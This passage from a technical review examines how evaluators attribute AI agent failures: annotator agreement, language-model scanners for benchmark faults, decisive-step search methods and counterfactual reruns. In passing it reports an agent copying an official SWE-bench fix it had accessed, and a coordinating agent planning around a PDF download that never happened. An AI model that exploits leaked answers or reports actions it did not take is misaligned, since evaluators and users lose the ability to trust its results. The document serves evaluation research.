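A label can also suggest the wrong remedy. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, the agent playing the product officer sometimes ended a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. MAST labels this as disobeying a role, which sounds like a weakness in the model. Cemri and colleagues changed the workflow so the chief executive had the final say, and report a 9.4% increase in the success rate. METR would call the failure spurious if the same change helped in most tasks.

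Under-specified intent is the most common category in the τ-bench runs, with 13 of 39. The agent may be at fault in these cases, since it can ask the customer for missing details, but the simulated customer may also have left out something it was supposed to mention.

The choice of critical step can also change the verdict. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent based its plan on a PDF download that had never happened. Much later, at step 51, a safety policy blocked the run. The annotators marked the invented download as the critical step, which suggests a real failure. AgentRx's automated diagnosis marked the block, which suggests a spurious one.

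MAST also has no counterpart for four AgentRx categories: invalid invocation, intent not supported, guardrails triggered and system failure. These include the two categories that most clearly indicate a spurious failure. A reviewer who used only MAST would have no label for a network outage and might record the agent's repeated attempts to connect as step repetition. When Barke and colleagues ran their automated diagnosis on 1,022 MAST transcripts, 7.6% received a label that MAST lacks.

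### Agreement on the responsible component and the decisive step

Some studies ask annotators for a fuller failure attribution, a judgement of what caused the failure and at which step. The decisive step is the one whose correction would have changed the outcome, but researchers word the instructions for identifying it differently. The invented run from the first section, in which the agent could not install a package and submitted two of three values, shows how much the wording matters.

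| Definition | Decisive step in the invented run |
|---|---|
| The earliest wrong step whose correction would have led to the right result | Step 4, the first repeat of the failed installation |
| The first failure from which the agent does not recover | Step 7, the script without the regression |
| The earliest point at which failure is inevitable | Step 9, the submission with 96% of the budget left |

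The failure looks like a loop to a reviewer who starts from step 4, an oversight or a missing skill to one who starts from step 7, and premature completion to one who starts from step 9.

The first definition comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, and Barke and colleagues use the second. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use the third, and also consider which component was supposed to catch a mistake. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent that was supposed to check it misses the error, the decisive step is the failed check, because the run could still have recovered until then.

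Taken literally, the third definition requires every possible continuation of the run to fail. Nobody can establish this by reading a transcript, and an agent whose outputs vary usually has some chance of recovering until it submits. Annotators therefore have to judge when recovery became unrealistic, and they may reasonably disagree.

Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three systems, including the coding agent SWE-Agent. Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled the runs. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In the first round, alpha was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then discussed uncertain cases until everyone agreed. The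 paper also describes dividing the runs evenly among the annotators, so it is unclear how many runs all three labelled in the first round.

Liu and colleagues studied hallucinations, which they define as plausible but false content. In 443 of their 693 runs, a hallucination led to a wrong final answer. Before discussion, annotators agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run was hallucinated, 81.9% on the category and 77.9% on the responsible step. On general-assistant tasks, agreement on the step was only 69.2%. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. Random guessing found the right step 8.7% of the time, and if annotators agreed by chance about as often, the corrected overall agreement on the step would be about 0.76.

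*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Three annotators independently labelled 536 failed runs on web tasks, using four broad categories derived from MAST. Each annotator could assign several categories but had to choose one as primary. Agreement on the primary category was 0.62 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. All three chose the same point in the run 73.9% of the time, and at least two did so 95.9% of the time. A fourth annotator then reviewed every run, and the final categories differed from the first three annotators' combined labels in 21% of runs.

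| Study | What the annotators decided | Runs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Whether each of 14 modes occurred | 15, over three rounds | Kappa 0.88 in the final rounds |
| Barke and colleagues | The label for the critical failure, from nine categories | 30 | Mean kappa 0.89 |
| Luan and colleagues | The primary category, from four | 536 | Kappa 0.62 |
| Chen and colleagues | The responsible component | Up to 220 | Alpha 0.72 |
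| Chen and colleagues | The decisive step | Up to 220 | Alpha 0.64 |
| Liu and colleagues | The responsible step | Up to 443 | 77.9%, not corrected for chance |

Agreement was lower with Luan and colleagues' four categories than with MAST's 14 modes, so the number of categories doesn't explain the differences. MAST's annotators could mark every failure they saw, while Luan and colleagues' annotators had to choose the most important one. Luan and colleagues' result may also be more typical of ordinary use, because it comes from many more runs and their annotators did not revise the categories together between rounds.

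### What high agreement does not prove

A high kappa after several rounds of discussion shows that the annotators have reached a shared understanding, but not that a new reviewer would assign the same labels from the written codebook alone. The annotators may have settled on unwritten rules, such as always blaming the planning agent when in doubt. To test the codebook, researchers would need to give it to people who took no part in writing it.

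Many of the runs were also short. Liu and colleagues' runs average 7.6 steps, and the median Flash run has three steps, each containing about eight smaller ones. The MAST transcripts are much longer, but the annotators only had to say whether a failure occurred somewhere in the run. None of these figures measures how well people would agree on the decisive step in a run with hundreds of tool calls, which has far more candidates.

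The choice of runs can make agreement easier or harder. Liu and colleagues removed runs on which four language models fully agreed, leaving harder cases. They also removed runs that ended without an answer because of turn limits, token limits or missing permissions. These are common causes of spurious failure, so the remaining runs are a poor test of whether annotators can recognise spurious failures.

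Knowing the outcome may make annotators agree by leading them to the same explanation. Once they know an answer is wrong, they look for a mistake that could have caused it, and an odd but harmless step starts to look decisive. Liu and colleagues' annotators saw both the correct answer and attributions suggested by language models. They had to verify these suggestions, but two people who start from the same suggestion are more likely to reach the same conclusion, whether or not it is right.

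Two annotators can also agree on a wrong label because they lack the same information. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failures from Who&When, an earlier data set that records the agents' outputs without their inputs. They found that in at least 21% of cases, developers could not reliably attribute the failure from those logs. For example, if a scaffold cut an important instruction from an agent's prompt, two annotators who see only the agent's output may both wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the instruction.

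### Labelling without the outcome

Researchers can reduce the influence of a known outcome by hiding it from annotators, or by having them label successful runs as well, to see whether a supposed cause of failure is equally common when agents succeed. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a study of debates in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own.

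Their human annotators also relied less on the taxonomy than those in most studies. Three people read each of 200 failed debates and described what went wrong before they saw any categories. The researchers could match 93.4% of the errors described to one of their detailed labels, which suggests that the taxonomy covers most of what people notice on their own.

The annotators then labelled the debates with the taxonomy. Their agreement, measured by Jaccard similarity, was 0.82 for the six broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed labels. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels two people share divided by the number that either of them used. If one person marks A, B and C and another marks B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The measure does not correct for chance, and annotators would often agree by chance on one broad category, failure to recover from an error, because it applied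 to 94.9% of failed debates.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4-nano, to review 500 successful debates. It read them without seeing the outcome or the correct answer and listed any errors for which it could quote evidence. It found at least one error in 91.2% of the debates, and an average of 2.4 per debate. The table compares these rates with those for failed debates.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
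|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing after correction | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors appeared in a third of the failed debates but were just as common in the successful ones, so a reviewer who read only the failed debates might have wrongly blamed these errors. Pitre and colleagues conclude that failed debates differ mainly in whether the agents recover from their mistakes.

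The large gaps in the last three rows need caution, because only the successful debates had outcome-blind labels. For the failed debates, the labelling model's instructions presupposed that something had gone wrong. A second part of the study made a fairer comparison by pairing 152 correct debates with 152 incorrect ones on the same questions and having another model label them all without knowing the outcome. Early agreement appeared in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones, so the original gap between 20% and 71% nearly disappeared. Knowledge of the outcome may explain much of that gap, but the second part also used stricter definitions and matched the questions, so it doesn't isolate that effect.

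Outcome-blind labels can also be unreliable. In two separate runs with nearly identical definitions, the labels for early agreement matched in 81.2% of debates, with a kappa of 0.62. The debates lasted at most five rounds in most tasks, and none involved long software projects or other work in which agents interact mainly through files and tools.

MAST labels for tool-using agents similarly differ in how closely they track failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), step repetition appeared in 71% of Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Incorrect verification appeared in 14% of successful runs and 66% of failed ones, though this gap partly follows from how the label is defined.

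An evaluator can adapt these checks by hiding the grades in a mixed set of successful and failed runs and asking reviewers to list every error with evidence. The evaluator may also have to remove the end of the transcript, since a message such as "flag accepted" reveals the result. Reviewers should then see the grades and review the runs again, because they cannot recognise an over-strict grader without knowing that it rejected the answer. An error that is equally common in successful and failed runs may still have caused some failures, but its presence in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused that failure. Pitre and colleagues advise against treating any of their labels as a single, definitive cause.

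### Agreement on whether a failure is spurious

No published study appears to have measured how well reviewers agree on whether a failed run is spurious or real. The agreement figures above are for symptoms, responsible components and decisive steps. They can't be used to estimate agreement on this question, because a reviewer who applies METR's definitions must also judge how easily someone could fix the problem and whether the fix would work on other tasks. For example, two reviewers can agree that an agent stopped too early at step 9 but disagree about whether a line in the prompt would have prevented it.

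The closest evidence on how far annotators agree that a failure is spurious comes from two audits of τ-bench Airline, which agreed with a kappa of 0.64. The auditors were deciding whether a task was faulty, which is a narrower question. They could also check the stored answers and the database, whereas annotators judging an agent's habits often have only the transcript.

Agreement at that level would leave a reported share of spurious failures quite uncertain. Suppose two reviewers each call half of 100 failed runs spurious and agree with a kappa of 0.6. They both call 40 runs spurious and disagree on another 20, so the share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on how they resolve the disagreements.

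Measuring this agreement on 100 runs would take two reviewers about 67 hours in total, at 20 minutes per run, and would give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.16 on a kappa of 0.6. With 400 runs, the work would take about 267 hours and the margin would be about ±0.08. Long transcripts would take more time, as would reading the task files and grading code, which reviewers need in order to recognise many spurious failures.

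## How well automated classifiers attribute failures

A large evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, far more than people can label by hand, so evaluators pass much of the reading to scanners, which are language models given a written rubric. The scanners' reliability depends on which fault they are looking for. In published tests, they caught nearly all cases of one fault but did little better than chance at detecting another. Related methods for finding the exact step where a long run went wrong usually pick the wrong step.

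### Building a scanner

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for this kind of analysis, and Dubois and colleagues give a longer guide in seven steps, with a scanner for refusals as their example. The work usually goes as follows:

1. Evaluators choose one question. "Why did the agent fail?" is too open, but someone else can check the answer to "Did a tool that the task requires stop working?" They also decide which errors matter. If they are looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, they can check each flag by hand, so the scanner mainly has to avoid misses. If they want to know how common a cause is, false flags matter too.
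2. They write a rubric. They read example transcripts, look for events that could be mistaken for the target, and narrow the question until it becomes a list of conditions.
3. They supply the task context. For τ-bench Airline, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the airline's policy and the answer key along with each transcript.
4. They run the model over the transcripts and have it answer on a fixed scale.
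5. They require evidence. The scanners that Mohl and colleagues built had to explain each grade and cite message numbers, so a reviewer could go straight to the relevant passage. In one SWE-bench Verified run, GPT-5.4 cited the message in which the agent opened the official fix and the later one in which it copied the fix, comment included.
6. They freeze the rubric and compare the scanner's labels with human labels on transcripts that played no part in writing it.

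Evaluators can then compare how often the label appears in failed and successful runs. If a supposed cause of failure is more common in successful runs, Kirgis and colleagues suspect a poor rubric or another evaluation problem.

Validating a classifier takes a lot of reading because the precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of confirmed cases of the fault. With 100 confirmed cases, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 0.5 is about ±10 percentage points. If the fault occurs in 10% of transcripts, reviewers have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 cases.

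Mohl and colleagues found few clear faults in their development transcripts, so they planted some, for example by making a tool return a server error or removing a tool that the prompt listed as available. They used these cases to develop the scanners, but not to measure their accuracy. A planted fault doesn't always change what the agent does. When the researchers gave agents the official solution in hidden instructions, the agents often still did the work honestly, and some submitted their own wrong answers.

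### Four scanners and five reviewers

Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four faults: a required tool or service that fails, an answer format the task leaves unclear, a task an agent can pass by guessing, and unintended access to the answer. They ran each scanner with GPT-5.4 and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same prompts.

Five human reviewers graded transcripts on the same scale the scanners used. A grade of 0 meant no evidence of a fault, 1 a potential fault, 2 a clear fault that did not seem to affect the validity of the result, and 3 a fault that affected whether runs passed. The researchers counted grades of 2 and 3 as positive. The reviewers split the transcripts among themselves and discussed ambiguous cases until they reached a consensus.

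For the final test, the researchers used transcripts from five benchmarks. A random sample would have contained few faults, so for each scanner they aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. They then weighted the results to correct for faults being more common in the sample than in the full set. For instance, if reviewers read 25 of 200 unflagged transcripts, each one counts as eight.

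Weighting can change a result considerably. GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 answer-format faults that the reviewers confirmed, an unweighted sensitivity of 70%. But the six it missed came from groups in which the reviewers had read only a small share of the transcripts, so each miss counted for many transcripts in the weighted sensitivity, which was 25%.

| Fault | Confirmed cases | Model | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity | F1 |
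|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 19 | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 (0.80–1.00) | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Guessing | 19 | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 (0.29–0.64) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Access to the answer | 62 | GPT-5.4 | 0.70 (0.58–0.84) | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Access to the answer | 62 | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 (0.33–0.53) | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 (0.13–0.51) | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 (0.27–0.70) | 0.89 | 0.37 |
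| Tool failure | 10 | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 (0.42–1.00) | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Tool failure | 10 | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 (0.00–0.46) | 0.92 | 0.14 |

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

GPT-5.4 found most of the tool failures, but about five in six of its flags were wrong (precision 0.16). Sonnet 4.6 flagged 17% of the transcripts with a tool failure and 8% of those without one, which is hardly better than flagging at random. The share of tool failures each model caught is very uncertain because the reviewers confirmed only ten.

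### Why tool failures are hard to recognise

Most of what a scanner needs to judge whether a task is guessable is in the task itself. An agent can pass a question with two possible answers half the time by luck, and the rubric set a threshold of a 10% pass rate from uninformed guessing. For tool failures, by contrast, the scanner often lacked the information about the benchmark's design that it needed to judge whether a failed command was a fault, and Mohl and colleagues note that many transcripts contained one. The two models also applied the same rubric differently, for example on whether CORE-Bench's missing packages were part of the task. Their agreement on tool failure was only 0.18 by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade more than small ones.

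The invented run from the first section shows how the wording of the instructions can change a score. Mohl and colleagues include missing dependencies in their general definition of a tool failure. Under their scanner prompt, however, a command line is working correctly if it runs a command and reports an error, and packages that an agent can install from the command line do not count as tools. A reviewer using the definition might therefore give the run a 3 for the missing `statsmodels` package, while a scanner using the prompt might give it a 0. The scanner might instead give it a 2 or 3 for the four time-outs, because an unreachable service also counts as a failure under the prompt.

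A scanner can also fail on transcripts unlike those used to develop it. The development set had no conversations between an agent and a customer. In one such conversation in the test set, from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a message revealed which order contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 reported this as a serious leak of the answer, but Sonnet 4.6 and the human reviewer saw nothing wrong.

These scanners could probably be improved. Mohl and colleagues refined the prompts by hand but did not systematically vary the context or the token budget, and they consider their results a reasonable lower bound. They also suspect that a scanner does worse when its rubric combines several questions. The guessing scanner, for example, had to judge both whether the task was guessable and whether the agent had guessed.

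The human labels may also be biased, because reviewers in the final test could see the scanner's output before grading. This may have helped them notice more faults, but it may also have drawn their grades towards the scanner's and made it look more accurate. GPT-5.4's specificity for tool failure rose from 0.74 on the development set, where reviewers could not see the output, to 0.89 in the final test. Scanners usually do better on the data their designers tuned them on, so the increase is a reason to suspect that the output influenced the reviewers' grades, although the two sets also contained different benchmarks, which could explain it.

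These figures also don't quite measure failure attribution. A grade of 2 covers a broken tool that the agent worked around, so a correct flag doesn't establish that the tool made the run fail. To find the cause of failure, an evaluator has to look at the grades of 3 separately, but with only ten confirmed tool failures in all, there are too few grades of 3 to test a scanner.

### Why most flags can be wrong

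When an event is rare, most of a scanner's flags can be false even if its error rates are respectable. If 5% of 1,000 runs contain a tool failure, a scanner with the sensitivity of 0.74 and specificity of 0.89 measured for GPT-5.4 would correctly flag about 37 runs and wrongly flag about 105.

- Of the 50 runs with a tool failure, it flags 37 and misses 13.
- Of the other 950, it wrongly flags 11%, or about 105.
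- It therefore flags 142 runs, of which 37 (26%) really contain a tool failure.

The same scanner looks much better when the fault is common.

| Runs with the fault | Correct flags per 1,000 runs | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22 | 107 | 17% |
| 5% | 37 | 105 | 26% |
| 20% | 148 | 88 | 63% |
| 50% | 370 | 55 | 87% |

The first row is close to the actual test. A precision of 0.16 with these error rates implies that roughly 3% of the transcripts contained a tool failure.

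The share of correct flags can't be compared between studies without knowing how common faults are in each. When Kirgis and colleagues audited τ-bench Airline, 66% of GPT-5's flags were correct, four times the share for tool failures. But its specificity was only 0.52, meaning it flagged 48% of the tasks that had no fault. Most of its flags were still correct because half of the tasks had a fault. If only 5% had, about 9% of its flags would have been correct.

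A scanner saves work even when many of its flags are false. In the example with 1,000 runs, a reviewer who reads only the 142 flagged transcripts finds 37 of the 50 tool failures with about a seventh of the reading. Someone still has to read a sample of the other 858 to estimate how many failures the scanner missed. The raw flag rate alone would put tool failures at 14% of runs instead of 5%. Evaluators can correct that rate if they know the scanner's error rates well enough, but if its sensitivity could be anywhere between 0.42 and 1.00, the corrected rate could also vary widely.

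To make half its flags correct when 5% of runs have the fault, the tool-failure scanner would need a specificity of about 0.96 with no loss of sensitivity. The other way to make a larger share of the flags correct is to scan runs in which the fault is more likely, such as those on tasks that almost every agent fails.

### When several models judge the same run

Evaluators can also have several models label each failure and send only disputed cases to people. In the labelling for ReCast, three model judges were unanimous on 766 of 1,496 failures (51%), and 384 (26%) needed manual review. This spares people most of the work, but only if the labels the models agree on are correct.

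Labels that two classifiers agree on still call for some caution. In the development set that Mohl and colleagues used, two models scanning for unintended access to the answer agreed on 266 transcripts, and their shared labels matched the human ones 94% of the time. But reviewers had found unintended access in 24 of these transcripts, and both models missed it in 12. The overall figure is high mainly because of the transcripts with no fault, which are easy to agree on. An evaluator who reviewed only the disagreements would have missed those 12 cases.

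The rule for combining the two models' labels affects how many failures are missed and how many are flagged falsely. If a flag from either model counts, the combined tool-failure scanner has a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.83. With a stricter rule that rounds down the average of the two grades, sensitivity falls to 0.10 and specificity rises to 0.97. Mohl and colleagues report that combinations often did better than either model alone, but in the final test a combination improved on the better model's F1 only for unclear answer formats, from 0.37 to 0.40.

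Running the same model twice is a weaker check because it measures consistency, and a model can make the same errors in every run. Repeated runs of GPT-5.4 with one rubric agreed with a weighted kappa of 0.74.

### Searching for the decisive step

A scanner usually answers a question about the whole run. Other methods try to find the decisive step, which is harder because the model has to follow how one mistake led to the next. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of this. Its data set, Who&When, has 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm designed most of these systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have 5 to 130 steps.

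The definition of the decisive step imagines a correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from it. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 },

the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts judged this from the logs, which took them about 84 hours in total. Depending on the expert, they were unsure of 15–30% of their own labels.

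Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the same task with three search strategies:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and the step.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first that it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

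The table gives the averages of two tests, one in which the model had access to the right answer to the task and one in which it did not.

| Strategy | Right agent, generated systems | Right step, generated systems | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| All at once | 53% | 13% | 54% | 4% |
| Step by step | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
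| Binary search | 37% | 20% | 44% | 7% |

Reading the whole log at once helped GPT-4o identify the responsible agent, probably because it could compare what all the agents had done, but it did not help identify the responsible step. On the short runs, this all-at-once strategy was worse than guessing at identifying the step, and the other two strategies were barely better than guessing. For Magentic-One runs with 93 to 130 steps, all three strategies had close to 0% accuracy in identifying the step.

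Allowing near misses makes the results look better than they are. The all-at-once strategy picked a step within five of the correct one in 43% of Magentic-One runs. But that window covers 11 steps, a third of a 33-step run, so random guesses would often fall inside it too.

The totals were more reliable than the individual labels. On the Magentic-One runs, the agent that every strategy blamed most often was also the one the experts blamed most often. Labels that are often wrong could therefore still help a team decide which part of its system to work on first. This is a modest result, since the comparison covered only four agents.

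GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Stronger reasoning models did not solve the problem at the time. With the step-by-step strategy, OpenAI's o1 found the right step in 14% of the Magentic-One runs, and DeepSeek R1 found it in 7%.

### Checking a run against explicit constraints

Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, gives the judge more information than the log alone. It first converts the log into a common format. A language model then writes constraints that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tools' specifications and the written policy, if there is one, so they apply to the whole run. Others depend on what has happened so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step passes or fails.

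In one customer-service run, for example, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx produced a constraint that the number had to match the tool's output, counted the options again and recorded a violation. A program can run a check like this, while a language model checks constraints that need interpretation. The judge then receives the transcript, the violations with their evidence, and a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the failure categories, and picks the critical step.

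Barke and colleagues report that AgentRx improves step accuracy by an average of 75% in relative terms over a version of the Who&When method that they adapted to their definition. The gain over a plain judge, GPT-5 given the transcript and the category definitions, is much smaller.

| Runs | Plain judge | With violations and checklist | Best version for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 29.9% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
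| Magentic-One | 32.6% | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| Flash | 80.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Earlier data sets | 51.9% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The headline figures use the best version of AgentRx for each group of runs. The middle column uses one version throughout, and its gain is nine or ten percentage points on two groups, three points on Magentic-One and zero on Flash. The best Flash result came from the checklist without any constraint violations. Flash runs are also very short, which makes the critical step easier to find.

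For sorting failures into spurious and real, the category matters more than the step, but the evidence on how well judges identify the category is thin. Only one of the 39 τ-bench runs was labelled a system failure, and the judge assessed it three times. Its accuracy on system failures rose from 0% to 67% when it was given the violations, which means it labelled that one run correctly in two of three attempts. With the checklist, the judge never correctly labelled a run with under-specified intent, the most common category, whether or not it was given the violations.

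Constraint violations can also draw the judge's attention away from a system failure. In one Flash run, a database query failed because of a problem with the service's endpoint, and the human annotators labelled the run a system failure. But AgentRx had produced mostly constraints about whether the agent used the right query and cluster, and these violations pointed the judge towards the agent's own actions.

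The cheaper version of AgentRx, which writes all its constraints at once, costs about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the plain judge. Both are far cheaper than a human annotator, so the choice between them depends mostly on whether the extra accuracy matters.

### Reading the model's internal signals

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang et al., 2026) locates the decisive step without asking a model to name it. It addresses a problem called downstream contamination, in which the steps after a mistake may contain error messages, contradictions and repeated attempts that make them look more suspicious than the mistake itself. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent later steps trying to recover on an irrelevant page. A method that scores each step separately may pick one of those recovery attempts instead of the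 wrong click.

The SOAP method feeds the transcript to an open-weight model and records the model's internal representation of each step as a vector. It uses a collection of other failed runs to find the main directions in which these vectors vary. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so an ordinary step tends to have a large component along some of these directions, while a decisive error tends to have a small one. If q is a step's average squared component along those directions, its base score is 1 / (q + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

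SOAP then passes some of the suspicion backwards. It uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model draws on earlier text as it processes later text, to estimate how strongly each step depends on the ones before it. The final score of step i is

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the base score, Bᵢ is the average score of later steps, weighted by how much they depend on step i, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much this counts. A plausible-looking step thus gets a high score if the suspicious steps after it depend on it.

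With the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the right step in 48% of the generated Who&When runs and 34% of the Magentic-One runs, without knowing the correct answer to the task. ErrorProbe, which prompts a model to diagnose the failure, reached 40% and 22% with the same model. SOAP's accuracy ranged from 23% to 62% across the five sets of runs that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested. ErrorProbe did better on Magentic-One runs from another collection, TraceElephant, where it reached 28% with GPT-4o, compared with SOAP's 23%.

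The Magentic-One result from Who&When comes from only 29 runs, the half of the 58 that were available for testing, so 34% is about ten runs. SOAP learns the directions from failed runs without step labels, but in practice it still needs some human labels because the researchers used labelled runs to choose γ and other settings.

In most of these tests, the method still picks the wrong step more often than the right one. Humans agree only moderately on which step was decisive, so some of the remaining error may come from the labels. Picking the wrong step also may not change the verdict on whether a failure is real or spurious. If an agent misreads a file at step 14 and acts on the misreading at step 16, a reviewer pointed to either step will find a real failure. But the verdict does change when the choice is between a block by a safety policy and an earlier invented fact, as it did in the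 Magentic-One run with the PDF. Both kinds of error lower step accuracy equally, so it can't be converted into an error rate for telling spurious failures from real ones.

### The same problem one level up

Using a language model to check an evaluation introduces a second evaluation, which has its own rubric and blind spots and also needs checking. Kirgis and colleagues consider this objection. They add that having a leading model read million-token transcripts several times is expensive, and that an evaluator with a fixed budget might learn more from extra runs or tasks.

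They reply that reading is easier than acting, so a model that cannot stay coherent over thousands of steps may still recognize whether a particular event occurred in a passage. They add that judging costs less than running the agent, because the agent's context goes through a model at every step, whereas a judge reads the transcript only a few times while the evaluators refine the rubric. They claim only that imperfect log analysis gives a useful signal at a reasonable price.

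The test results support the first part of the reply for some questions but not for others. When the question is narrow and the evidence is in the text, as with a guessable answer or a standard refusal, a model can judge the transcript competently even if it could not do the task. Finding the decisive step is much closer to doing the task, because the judge has to know what the agent should have done instead. If the agent wrote a subtly wrong algorithm because its model doesn't understand the problem, a judge built on a similar model may accept the algorithm and blame a harmless later step.

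Checking can stop at human labels, but only for the kinds of transcripts that people have labelled. Mohl and colleagues found that reviewers often reasonably disagreed about what counted as a fault, and they think a scanner tuned to one benchmark might eventually do better than human graders. A comparison with human labels could not show that it did, because every fault the scanner found and the reviewers missed would count as a false flag. A reviewer can settle some of these disputes by checking the messages the scanner cites against the task files, which is one reason to require evidence even from a scanner with good accuracy figures.

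## Testing an attribution by fixing the suspected cause and running again

Saying that a run failed because a package was missing implies that it would have succeeded with the package installed. A transcript can show that the package was missing and that the agent then failed, but not whether the agent would have failed anyway. A label based on reading alone therefore can't separate a cause from something else that occurred in the same run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in the run should back the claim with an experiment.

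Evaluators change only the suspected cause, rerun the agent several times, and compare the results with reruns in which they changed nothing. For the invented run in the first section, they could run the agent 20 times with `statsmodels` installed and 20 times without it. If the agent passes 16 times with the package and 4 times without, the missing package explains much of the failure. If it passes 4 times in both groups, they need another explanation.

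The experiment also gives a conversion rate, the share of spurious failures that would become successes if their cause were fixed. Evaluators need this rate to correct a reported score.

### Why unchanged repeats are necessary

Suppose an agent passes a task 30% of the time. In 100 runs it fails 70 times, and if the evaluators repeat those 70 runs unchanged, about 21 will pass by chance. Now suppose they install a package first and 35 of the 70 (50%) pass. About 21 of those 35 would have passed without the package. If the package never turns a pass into a failure, it accounts for the other 14 or so, which is 29% of the 49 runs that would have failed again. Adding all 35 to the original 30 passes would give a score of 65%, which overstates the agent's 50% pass rate with the package installed.

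Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built this comparison into a benchmark. Small agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. When a run fails, a second model reads the transcript and proposes one replacement action. The benchmark restores the run to the moment before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times, then five more times with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is

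effect of the fix = (successes with the new action / 5) − (successes with the original action / 5).

For the benchmark, researchers selected 62 runs that consistently failed when restarted before the first irreversible action, such as a refund. Only 3.5% of those restarts succeeded. When the researchers restarted the same runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% succeeded. Part of the gap arises because they used the first test to select the runs, but chance success can also depend on where a run restarts. Repeats with and without the fix should therefore start at the same step.

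Other agents and tasks give very different rates. Canale and Soulis cite 6.9% for unguided reruns in a data set from Luan and colleagues. In a small pilot with a stronger agent, which passed 92% of its tasks, they found only three tasks that the agent failed in at least two of three attempts. Even these runs succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time when restarted with the original action. A reviewer who changed something in those runs could easily have mistaken the agent's own recovery for an effect of the change.

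Subtracting the success rate of the unchanged repeats can also change which fixes look better. Actions proposed by GPT-6 Luna led to success in 48.7% of continuations, compared with 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. After subtraction, Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 42.9 points compared with 37.1 for Luna, though the study was too small to establish a difference.

Five repeats in each group are too few to settle the cause of a single failure. If the fix does nothing and three of the ten runs pass, all three will be among the fixed runs one time in twelve. Evaluators need about 93 runs in each group to distinguish a pass rate of 50% from one of 30% with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. They can reach that number by pooling runs from many tasks with the same fault, but the result is then an average for that fault and doesn't establish why each run failed.

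Scores on whole benchmarks also vary between runs. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test of different prompts and sampling settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and Epoch AI saw about as much variation even when it used the same implementation each time. An evaluator who changed a prompt and gained five points on a set this small could not assume that the prompt caused the gain.

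### Changing only the suspected cause

Evaluators can restart the whole task or resume the failed run just before the suspected fault. A full restart needs no special tooling, but the agent may take a different route and never reach the fault. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of how scaffolds manage an agent's context, rejects full reruns partly for this reason and instead edits the context at a single decision point.

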